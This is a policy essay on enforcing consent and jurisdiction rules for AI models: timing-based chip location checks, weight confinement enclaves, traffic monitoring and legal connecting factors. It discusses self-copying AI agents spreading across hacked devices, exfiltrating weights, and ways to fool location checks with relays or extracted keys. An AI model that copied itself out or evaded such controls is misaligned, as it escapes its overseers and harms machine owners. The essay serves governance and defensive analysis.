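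Some chips can sign reports about themselves. Each contains a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip. Nvidia uses such signatures in Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring AI chips, but only for its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Software on the customer's server collects measurements of the chip's configuration, the chip signs them, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. A pass means the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), but the signature alone doesn't show where the chip is.

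Adding a satellite positioning receiver would not help much. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that fake signals can make a receiver report the wrong location and that real signals often can't get through a data centre's walls. The main proposals therefore rely on timing.

### How far away a chip could be

Suppose a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is random. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and has to go both ways, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

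The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. An operator trying to cheat could place the chip somewhat beyond the limit by using a radio link, since radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A regulator who wanted a limit that no equipment could beat would have to set it at 1,500 kilometres instead of 1,000.

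A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the operator can add delay. If a chip in the same building as the landmark waited 30 milliseconds before answering, its reply would show only that it was within 3,000 kilometres. Timing therefore helps an operator show that a chip is where it should be, but it doesn't help a government find a hidden one.

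A chip can only be in one place, so proving that it is in State B also proves that it isn't in State E. This inference fails for a model, because another copy could be running in State E at the same time. To show that a model was absent from State E, the developer would have to account for every machine that might hold a copy.

Timing also works badly near borders. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after one millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres. That circle includes part of southern Malaysia, about a kilometre away across a strait, and the Indonesian island of Batam. A second landmark would narrow the area to the overlap of two circles, which could still include more than one country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the measurement can be very precise if the landmark is very close. But even a tenth of a millisecond of unexplained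 delay adds 10 kilometres to the radius, so the landmark might have to be in the same data centre. In that case the host state would already know about the building and could send an inspector.

American export officials can tolerate larger location errors than officials running a consent regime could. They mainly want to know whether a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre has gone to China, and the Chinese mainland is well over 1,000 kilometres from Malaysia. Under a consent regime, Malaysia and Singapore would each decide whether to allow a copy, so officials would have to distinguish between buildings a few kilometres apart on opposite sides of the border.

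### Tests on rented chips

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how well timing can locate chips rented from cloud companies. They did not use signed replies, because many rented chips don't offer them to customers. In one test, they timed signals between 30 landmarks and a machine that was supposedly in Sofia. The smallest circle these timings gave had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The results ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. The researchers needed other network evidence to exclude Reykjavik, including the machine's address, which belonged to a Bulgarian telecommunications company.

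Two later tests used more landmarks. The first placed a B200 chip within 44 kilometres of the data centre where the provider said it was. The nearest landmark had received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was within 79 kilometres of that landmark. The second test placed a V100 chip within 270 kilometres of its stated site, using a nearest reliable landmark that could only narrow the location to within 298 kilometres. Each test ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. In the B200 test, they had to discard one of 169 landmarks that reported an impossibly fast reply, apparently because its owner had registered it in the wrong place. The figures of 44 and 270 kilometres are distances from the sites the provider stated, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a location that somebody had checked in person.

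An operator could try to defeat the test with a relay, a computer in the permitted country that answers the landmark quickly while a chip elsewhere does the work. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this by identifying each chip from tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory, a pattern that a different chip would not reproduce. But in the B200 test, the landmarks timed replies from the machine's network connection rather than the chip itself, so a relay might still supply the fast reply and pass on the real chip's pattern.

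Signed replies are safer, because the chip has to sign each new number and a relay can only add delay. But if somebody extracted the chip's secret key, a computer beside the landmark could sign replies in its place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider key extraction the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

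### Nvidia's scheme and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has started to use timing commercially. Its optional software estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia has confirmed that it can show which country a chip is in, but its description of the service gives no measured accuracy.

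This requirement comes from Nvidia, not from a statute. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders agreed to attach the act, along with other bills, to the annual defence bill, which had not passed when Eastland reported the agreement in early December.

An industry association that includes Nvidia had called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong country.

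The technology is fairly cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites an estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. But it works only once the chips are installed and connected to a network, so it would miss a theft during shipping. The new owners of smuggled chips would also have no reason to let them respond to a landmark. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) repeats an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

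Avellar and Grunewald suggest running timing checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspectors can also be deceived. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server company Super Micro set up non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, of servers they had already sent to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

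### From the chip to the model

Even if officials knew where every AI chip was, they would not know which models were on them. The same chip can run a translation model in the morning and a hacking agent in the afternoon. To link a chip's location to a model, the chip could also sign a hash of the weights it has loaded. A hash is a short number computed from the whole file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. Scher and Thiergart describe a related check, in which protected areas of the chip help confirm that the model being evaluated is the one in use.

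A developer could use this to prove that a chip in State B was running the model that State B had approved. But somebody hiding a model could leave it unreported, or change one weight, which would produce a new hash without noticeably affecting what the model does. A copy stored on an ordinary disk would not involve an AI chip at all.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor. This makes sense for their example of limiting large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. Two H100s can hold 140 gigabytes of weights with memory to spare, and many smaller models don't need specialised chips.

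Examining a model's weights does not help much in locating it either. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that a researcher who examined models published by Chinese companies found signs that the developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That evidence could not show whether the chips were in China or in a data centre abroad.

### Keeping the weights in a few buildings

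A developer could keep its weights in a few known buildings and make them very hard to remove, instead of relying on others to find copies. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every running copy. They consider it promising to stop the weights from leaving a data centre and then watch that data centre closely. They think governments could soon verify many agreements on AI, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries being monitored. Physical inspections could begin immediately, but most of the technical methods Scher and Thiergart review need years of research.

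*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what such confinement would involve. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, which might involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The preliminary draft would put computers with direct access to the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Equipment at the enclave's boundary would physically limit how fast data could leave, even if other defences failed. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives or other physical media.

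With a limit of one megabit per second, an enclave could send out about 100 replies a second, at 300 tokens each, but a 140-gigabyte file would take 13 days even if it used the whole connection. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 17 months. Rounding the weights to four bits would cut these times to about three days and four months respectively, so the operator would still have to watch what was leaving. The limit protects small models much less, since a 4.5-gigabyte file could leave in ten hours.

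Confinement would make a consent rule much easier to enforce. To open a new enclave in State B, the developer would have to send the weights on a drive, which someone would carry across the border on a known date. State B could ask for proof of its consent before the drive left State A. The drive would have much of what makes a crate of maize easy to regulate.

The same limit would make it impractical to train one model in several places, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-1. An uncompressed update can be about as large as the model, so each one could take as long to send as the weights.

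Thiergart and colleagues accept that geographically distributed training may be infeasible under their draft. They mention exchanging updates once a day on physical media as a speculative option. They leave open whether encryption can secure long-distance connections between enclaves against the most capable states. If it can't, the requirement to use physical media could severely restrict distributed training or rule it out.

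The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, wants developers to have the option of reaching this level by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. That schedule is demanding because some of the necessary buildings and chips take years to plan, and today's chips don't meet the requirements. The draft leaves measures specific to misaligned AI systems for later versions, although its limit on outbound data would slow both a thief and a system trying to copy itself out.

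The planned SL5 network would have no connection to outside networks, so it suits a developer's most dangerous internal models much better than a commercial service whose customers send requests from all over the world.

### Noticing a large transfer

A model that isn't confined might still attract attention when it moves. Commenting on Palisade's self-copying experiment, offensive cybersecurity specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be very noticeable, according to Futurism. He thought even moderate monitoring would make such an attack much less impressive.

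At one gigabit per second, 100 gigabytes take a little over 13 minutes to send. A company should notice this if the server normally sends only a few hundred megabytes a day. It would stand out much less at a cloud company where customers regularly move large backups. An attacker could spread the transfer over ten days, using just under one megabit per second, less than many video calls. But the slower transfer would give the company more time to discover the break-in.

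O'Reilly's argument is weaker for small models. A model with nine billion weights takes up 4.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight, about as much as a high-definition film. Sending it would take 36 seconds at one gigabit per second, or six minutes at 100 megabits per second, and most households would not notice. Models of this size ran on most of the cheap devices in Anthropic's tests. If an agent downloads the weights from a public site, as some of Palisade's did, the transfer also looks like any other download.

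A state monitoring all the traffic across its border would have a harder task than a company monitoring its own network. Suppose a million files larger than four gigabytes enter the country each day, and ten are unauthorised models. A detector that found all ten and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would still produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Encryption would usually prevent officials from opening the files to check. Monitoring the volume of traffic is therefore useful mainly to companies that know what is normal on their own networks.

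### Where a location rule could be enforced

A location rule would be easiest to enforce for closed models in declared data centres. The host state could license the building, inspect it and require the provider to keep logs. It could compare the logs with signed reports from the chips, and use timing to check that the chips had not moved. The developer might still keep an undeclared copy elsewhere, but its employees would probably know about it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of agreement. These checks would be much less effective against a government running a secret copy for itself.

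Open-weight models on rented servers are harder to supervise, because the provider knows where the server is but often not what is running on it. Providers could check some of their customers' declarations. This would work reasonably well for businesses, though a customer could declare a refused model under another name.

A location rule would be nearly unenforceable on private machines before something goes wrong. A person in Kenya could run a 13.5-gigabyte model on a home computer without an internet connection, so no provider would have a log of it and no landmark could contact the chip. The police might find the copy if a victim's complaint led them to the computer, but they would struggle to prove that it had crossed a border, because the owner might have got it from a neighbour's drive. It would be much easier to prove that the person possessed or ran a model that Kenya had refused.

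## Whether location is the right basis for jurisdiction

If Kenya banned possessing or running a refused model, it would not have to prove that a copy had crossed its border. But the ban would apply because the person and the computer were in Kenya, so it would still rely on location. Location here is a connecting factor, a fact that ties a matter to one state's law. Other possible factors are the home of the company that controls the model, the place where people use it and the place where it does harm.

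Since the 1990s, lawyers have argued over whether location should determine jurisdiction on computer networks. They mostly had websites and emails in mind, so their arguments need testing on a model that runs in many places at once. Suppose a developer in State A runs 1,000 instances of a closed model, 600 in State B, 300 in State D and 100 in State E, and has customers in 50 countries.

### The dispute over the borderless internet

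Johnson and Post (1996) argued in *Law And Borders* that networks were breaking four links between place and law. Governments normally have power over what happens in their territory, an act normally has its strongest effects nearby, the people who live under a law have the best claim to shape it, and a physical border gives travellers notice that different rules apply beyond it. Online, a message reaches another continent as easily as the next street, and the people at each end may not know where the other is. Brazilians can open a website in Belgium as easily as one in Brazil, so the Brazilian site affects them no more than the Belgian one.

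Johnson and Post also objected to basing jurisdiction on effects. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate gambling on a foreign website because a Minnesotan could reach it. They replied that, by that logic, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American websites, and every site would be subject to every country's law at once. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place whose users and system operators would make its law. Governments would defer to this law unless it seriously harmed people who never went online, much as they let churches and stock exchanges make rules for their members.

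Goldsmith (1998) replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that online transactions still involve people in one territory dealing with people in another, and sometimes cause real harm. He thought the sceptics relied on a nineteenth-century view that each event had one place and one governing law. Courts had since accepted that several states could regulate the same conduct: the state where it happened, the states where it had substantial effects, and the home states of the people involved. In Hartford Fire Insurance v. California (1993), for example, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers for conduct that was lawful in England, because the conduct had substantial effects in the United States.

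Goldsmith considered this overlap less alarming than it sounds, because making a rule is easier than enforcing it. A state can generally enforce its law only against people who are present or have assets in its territory, whom it can extradite, or against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgment. When the source of the harm is abroad, the state can still act on local users, internet providers and the banks that handle payments. These measures only have to make the activity burdensome enough to keep it at an acceptable level, even if some of it continues.

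In *Against 'Against Cyberanarchy'* (2002), Post answered that rules that work when a few transactions cross borders may not work when nearly all of them do.

Each of the 1,000 instances is on a machine in State B, D or E, so Johnson and Post's claim that events on the network happen everywhere but nowhere in particular is wrong about them. Their point about effects holds up better, because a customer in State C gets much the same answer from any instance. Their remedy fits self-copying systems badly. They argued that nobody enters cyberspace by accident, since entering requires a screen and usually a password, but an agent can install a copy on a television box whose owner never entered cyberspace or agreed to anyone's rules.

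Goldsmith's approach works fairly well for the developer's commercial service. State D can order the cloud company there to shut down its 300 instances. If the developer then serves State D's customers from State B, State D can order local banks to block their payments. This should influence a company that wants paying customers, but a self-copying system has no customers to lose.

The overlap that Goldsmith accepts is also a bigger problem for a consent regime than for the laws he had in mind. After an accident, three states can each apply their own law, and the developer may have to pay damages in all three. If the developer needs consent beforehand, every additional state has a veto. If each of the 50 customer countries had a 2 per cent chance of refusing and decided independently, they would all agree about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). With 190 countries, that would fall to about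 2 per cent. A treaty could avoid this by limiting each refusal to the refusing state's own territory or residents, but only if the developer could keep the model out of one country without withdrawing it from the others.

### Data compared with money

*The Un-Territoriality of Data* (Daskal, 2015) revived the case against territory, with a focus on police searches. Territorial rules assume that a thing has an identifiable, stable location and that this location ought to matter. Daskal argues that data undermines both assumptions. An email from Germany to France may pass through the United States. A document saved in Washington may be stored in Ireland, with copies elsewhere, and software usually chooses the location without telling the owner. A patient's name and drug history may even be stored in different places, so the record makes sense only when a program combines them.

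The owner therefore has no real notice of which country's law applies, and governments can exploit the arrangement. Daskal asks whether American officials could avoid constitutional limits on searching data in the United States by searching a backup copy abroad. Similarly, if State D refused a developer's model, the developer could serve State D from the instances in State E.

Daskal also considers acts that begin in one country and take effect in another. American border agents shot and killed two Mexican teenagers from the US side of the border, and the courts treated the shootings as taking place in Mexico, where the victims were. In United States v. Gorshkov, FBI agents in Seattle copied data from a computer in Russia, and the court treated this as a search outside the United States. By the same reasoning, an AI agent in Virginia that opens private files on an Australian server acts in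 Australia. That would help an Australian prosecutor, but not an authority that needs to give consent in advance, because Australia's involvement may be unknown until the agent picks its target.

Woods (2016) argues in *Against Data Exceptionalism* that data is much less unusual than Daskal suggests. Courts have long assigned locations to things that nobody can touch. They usually place a debt where the debtor lives, a company's shares where the company is incorporated, and a trademark where it is registered. Money, like data, can cross a border instantly, and banks mix and divide their customers' deposits, which works because customers accept different banknotes back. The same asset can have one location for tax and another for a lawsuit. Often a court does not need to locate the asset at all, because it has power over somebody who can produce it.

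Woods concedes that data is easier to copy and store in several places than money or debts are, but says this does not necessarily change the core of the analysis. His example, the ClearCorrect case, gives little support to this claim because it concerned whether a file is an "article", not which of several copies matters.

The comparison with money fails here. If a court freezes a bank account containing $1 million, the owner can't spend that money. If State D seizes its 300 instances, the developer still has 700 and can start 300 more elsewhere, probably within the hour. Seizure usually works because the owner no longer has the thing seized, but the developer loses only some computing power.

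Woods's point about power over a person is much stronger. A court could stop all 1,000 instances with an order to the developer, without knowing where any of them were. This works only while one party controls every copy, as the developer of a closed model normally does.

Daskal's argument about notice is also weaker for developers than for people who send emails. A developer chooses which cloud regions will hold its weights, so it is fair to expect it to follow the law there. The argument is much stronger for the developer's customers, who may not know which region processed their requests, and for people whose machines hold copies they never asked for.

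Svantesson replied in *Against 'Against Data Exceptionalism'* that Woods had not refuted the view that data is different and had misunderstood the jurisdictional issues. It helps to separate three powers that "jurisdiction" can refer to: making rules, deciding cases and enforcing the result. State C could pass a law about the instances in State B, and its courts might hear a claim from a local victim, but it could not send its police to State B to switch the machines off. A consent regime adds the power to decide before anything has happened, which this debate hardly considers.

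### Systems that seem to belong to no state

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that some harmful AI systems may be impossible to link to any specific jurisdiction. Taken literally, this is rarely true of a running copy, because nearly every computer is in some state's territory. Even a computer on a ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag the ship flies, and one on a satellite is under that of the state that registered the satellite.

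The warning is more convincing as a claim about evidence. If copies are running on thousands of hacked devices, each device is in some country, but investigators may not know which country or who started the first copy. The developer's 1,000 instances have links to State A, the three host states and all the customers' countries, so the problem there is instead choosing among too many jurisdictions.

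Chesterman argues that regulation requires the active involvement of states. He proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to coordinate them and help enforce "red lines", one of which would forbid AI that nobody can contain. Such a ban may suit self-copying systems better than a consent rule, because releasing such a system would be unlawful whether or not a copy crossed a border. States would still have to find and punish whoever broke the ban.

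### Control by the operator

The leading dispute over location and control began in December 2013, when American investigators served a warrant on Microsoft for a customer's emails. The emails were in a data centre in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not reach Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's employees could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. According to Daskal, a magistrate judge and a district court both accepted that the provider's location was decisive.

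In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft. It held that the law in question protected the privacy of stored communications, and that the invasion of privacy would take place in Dublin, where Microsoft would have to access the emails. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. In March, before the court had ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The court then dismissed the case as moot.

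Congress had good practical reasons to move away from location. The usual alternative was to ask another government for help under a treaty. Woods describes how such a request passes from the police to a diplomat, the US Justice Department, a local federal prosecutor, a judge and finally the company. The process took ten months on average. In the 2015 fiscal year, the department received 2,183 foreign requests for computer records, nearly twice as many as the year before, and its backlog of foreign requests of all kinds had grown to more than 12,000.

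These figures should worry anyone designing a consent regime for AI. Ten months is only slightly longer than the 270 days allowed under the Cartagena Protocol, and one of the world's best-funded justice departments fell behind on a few thousand requests a year.

An operator-based rule for AI would apply when a company decided to deploy a model, wherever the machines were. In the example, the developer would ask State A for one licence covering all 1,000 instances. State A could attach conditions or order the developer to shut everything down, and it would keep that authority if the weights moved from State D to State F. The rule would also cover remote use, since the developer controls the model even when no copy moves.

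The main drawback for a consent regime is that the state where the company has its headquarters would issue the licence, and the receiving countries would have no say, as with the American letter of June 2026. A company might also move its headquarters to a state with weaker rules. Goldsmith notes that corporations already reincorporate to avoid laws they dislike.

Two states may give the same company conflicting orders. Daskal warned that if the United States claimed the right to compel production of data anywhere, it could hardly object when China or Russia did the same. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel an order if complying would risk breaking another country's law, but only for certain customers and only if that country has an agreement with the United States.

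Operator control fails altogether when nobody has control, as with published weights or a self-copying system on stolen machines.

### The user's country and the place of harm

If jurisdiction depended on the user's location, the developer would need consent before opening its service to a country's residents, as suggested earlier for remote use. The number and location of the copies would not matter. Johnson and Post doubted that anyone could reliably match online activity to physical places, while Goldsmith expected filtering to become cheaper. OpenAI's temporary withdrawal from Italy suggests that Goldsmith was closer to right about large companies. But a rule based on the user's location would not cover an agent like the one that opened the Medicare files, and it would be hard to apply to someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

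The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines several connecting factors. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to organisations in the EU that use AI systems in their work. The widest provision covers providers and professional users outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

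Suppose a German employer hires a company in Kenya to rank job applicants, and the company uses an AI system in Nairobi to do it. The Act can apply because the employer uses the ranking in Germany, even though the model never enters the country and nobody there sends it a question. Otherwise, the employer could avoid the rules by sending its applicants' files abroad.

The provision is harder to apply when it is hard to predict where output will end up. A programmer in Nairobi might use a model to write code and publish it, and a German company might find it a year later. The Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", which would probably exclude this case. It is also unclear whether an agent's commands count as output used in the EU when they damage a German hospital's computers and nobody in Germany wanted them.

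The Act does not generally require official consent before a foreign model enters the EU, but a consent regime could copy two of the Act's features. Most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market. This gives regulators somebody local to hold to account, which deals with Goldsmith's point about enforcement. The developer of a model that meets the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk must also notify the European Commission within two weeks.

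Effects alone would be a poor trigger for prior consent. They are a good basis for compensation, because by then a court knows who suffered the harm and where. Consent has to be sought earlier, when a general-purpose model with customers in 50 countries might affect any of them, or a country where it has no customers. A treaty could require consent from every state that might foreseeably suffer harm, but this would revive Johnson and Post's objection that everything online would be subject to every state's law.

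### The company that rents out the machines

The duty could also fall on cloud companies, since many developers rent their computing power. Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues for such companies to act as intermediaries for governments. The companies would help secure models and equipment, keep records, verify customers' reports and enforce the rules by withdrawing access. A company in State D could ask for proof of State D's consent before letting the developer load its weights, much as an airline checks a visa before boarding.

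The trigger would be a customer's request to rent machines for a particular model. This gives the authority a company to hold responsible and a clear moment to act, and it needs far fewer officials than checking every customer directly. But Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how such checks would operate once a model is in use. A customer who trains a large model makes a long-term commitment and is easy to identify, whereas requests to a finished model are small, numerous and often come from other programs. Checking the model once, when the developer first loads it, would avoid much of this work.

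Such a rule would also give a few large companies great influence. Daskal observes in *Borders and Bits* that multinational companies increasingly decide whose rules govern the data they manage. A cloud company with regions in 30 countries might apply the strictest country's rules everywhere, or stop offering a model in countries whose procedures were too burdensome. The rule would not reach people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

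It is also uncertain which state the cloud company answers to. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins and colleagues, divides a country's control over computing power into three levels: how much AI computing power is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The paper applies this framework to nine leading cloud providers that together hold about 70 per cent of the global market.

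Each level can involve a different country. If a Chinese company owns a data centre in Kenya that contains American chips, Kenya has the territory, China has the provider and the United States has the chip maker. Kenya can inspect the building or cut off its power. China can order the company's managers to remove a model. The United States can refuse to supply more chips, but this would do little to stop a copy already running in the building.

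A territorial consent rule would require only Kenya's consent, even if Kenya depended on the other two countries to keep the data centre working. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term "interdependence sovereignty" for the ability of public authorities to regulate what flows across their borders. Kenya could have this power in law but be reluctant to use it if refusing a model might mean losing chips or investment.

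The second and third levels are also highly concentrated. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the Oxford study found a handful of companies had built most of the infrastructure it examined, and that nearly all of this infrastructure ran on one maker's chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of the computing power for the most advanced models at about 90 per cent. A rule based on the nationality of providers would therefore be fairly easy to administer, since two governments could handle most of it, but the other 190 or so would have little say.

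Some governments already consider both location and ownership. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* reports that the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers for cloud services, with different requirements for European ownership and location depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. A consent regime could similarly require only the host state's consent for ordinary models, but also the consent of the provider's home state for dangerous ones. This would add a second veto, but it would also give a second government the power to order a shutdown.

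### Certifying a whole country

States could approve one another's regulators instead of individual companies or models, as Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify countries whose rules and enforcement met common standards. Participating states could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal is based on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well states oversee aviation safety.

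The CLOUD Act contains a smaller version of this idea. The US attorney general can certify that another country's law protects privacy and civil liberties well enough, and Congress then has 180 days to object. If it doesn't, the two countries' investigators can send certain requests directly to each other's companies, so one decision about a country replaces thousands about individual requests. The first such agreement, with the United Kingdom, took effect in October 2022.

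For AI models, consent would be required when the developer's home country lacked a certificate. If State A had one, its developers could deploy models in other participating states without a separate review of each model. This would make the workload manageable for small countries and give State A a strong reason to regulate its developers properly. It would also partly answer Wilson's objection that one permissive country can expose all the others, because a permissive country would lose access to markets and chips.

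Certification would not remove the need for a connecting factor. Somebody would still have to decide whether a model that a company in State A trained in State B and ran in State D came from A, B or D. A certificate would also show only that a country had competent regulators, not that State C was willing to accept a particular risk. The United States and China probably would not let an international body judge their regulators, and refusing certification to either of them would be very damaging for everyone else.

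### The connecting factors compared

A connecting factor is useful for prior consent if it identifies which state to ask, which person or company has to ask, and a time to ask before the model arrives or starts to act. The table shows which of these each factor identifies. The column for sent weights assumes the sender knows the recipient.

| Connecting factor | Weights sent abroad | Model in a foreign data centre | Requests routed between regions | Remote use | Copies nobody sent |
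|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the copy | State, person, moment | State, person, moment | State, person, moment | None | State |
| Control by the operator | State, person, moment | State, person, moment | State, person, moment | State, person, moment | None |
| Place of the user | State, person, moment | State, person, moment | State, person, moment | State, person, moment | None |
| Place of effects or output | State, person | State, person | State, person | State, person | State |
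| Compute host | State, person, moment (if the recipient rents machines) | State, person, moment | State, person, moment | None | State, person (if the machine is rented) |
| Certification of the country | State, moment | State, moment | State, moment | State, moment | State (if someone traces the source) |

When requests are routed between regions, a location rule applies when a region first receives the model. Remote use requires no new copy and no new machine, so neither a location rule nor a rule based on the compute host applies to it. Under certification, no individual has to ask for consent, because the duty falls on a government.

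Operator control and user location both give an answer in the same cases, but they identify different states. Operator control usually leads to the developer's own government, whose licence would in effect be an export licence. The user's country comes much closer to being the state that a consent regime is supposed to protect, so it seems the better basis for commercial services. The copy's location is a useful additional basis when the copy could do harm in the host state without having any users there, for instance if thieves stole the weights.

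If the developer publishes the weights, only operator control still offers a practical moment, which is before the upload.

None of the factors provides all three for copies that nobody sent. A location rule at least lets a state act once somebody has found the copy.

### A machine that some state can seize

The best argument for keeping location as the basis for jurisdiction is that every running copy depends on processors, electricity and usually a network connection, which the local authorities can seize or cut off. They can do this without knowing who built the model, who owns the weights or whether anyone sent the copy, so the argument applies equally to closed, open-weight and stolen models.

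The other factors also depend on this power. If a court in State C orders a developer in State A to stop a copy running in State B and the developer ignores the order, someone has to go to the machines in State B. Daskal notes that enforcing the law in another state's territory without permission breaches its sovereignty, so State C can't just send its own officers. Only State B can lawfully act there, apart from special arrangements such as Estonia's data embassy. On this view, location is the right basis for jurisdiction because it identifies the one government that can physically stop a given copy.

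Location is a convincing basis for jurisdiction when it comes to enforcement, and more so for large models than for small ones. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating AI computing power in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. If a model could run only in a few dozen large data centres, the governments hosting them could realistically shut down every copy.

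But the power to seize a machine does little to enforce prior consent, because police can seize a copy only after it has arrived and somebody has found it, and finding it is often difficult. The host state may also have little reason to act. If the 300 instances in State D defraud people only in State C, State D pays for an investigation and its data centre loses a paying customer, while State C gets the benefit.

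Seizing one machine also leaves the other copies running. Suppose a self-copying system has 1,000 copies and the authorities stop 99 per cent of them in a day. If the remaining ten double daily, as Anthropic expected such a population to do at first, there will be 1,280 after a week. Stopping 99 per cent of a shipment of dangerous chemicals would be a great success, because the remaining 1 per cent could not multiply.

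If the number of copies doubles each day and the authorities then stop a share *p* of them, 1,000 copies become 2,000 × (1 − *p*) by the end of the day, which is a decrease only if *p* is more than one half. Host states would therefore have to find and stop more than half of all copies every day until none were left. Requests that take ten months to pass between governments would be too slow for this.

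A faster procedure already exists for electronic evidence. Under the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, one state can ask another to preserve stored data immediately and send the full legal request later. The data must normally be preserved for at least 60 days, and every party must keep a 24-hour contact point. An AI treaty could oblige a host state to suspend a suspected copy within hours of a warning and decide afterwards whether to delete it. Suspending a copy on a television box would do little damage if the warning was wrong, but a hospital's server would need more care because switching it off could hurt patients.

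Such a treaty would make each host state responsible for stopping the copies on its territory, even though no one had asked it to admit them. It would still work only if nearly every state with many vulnerable machines took part. If one large country ignored the warnings, copies there could keep doubling until they ran out of machines, and could spread back to countries that had already removed theirs.
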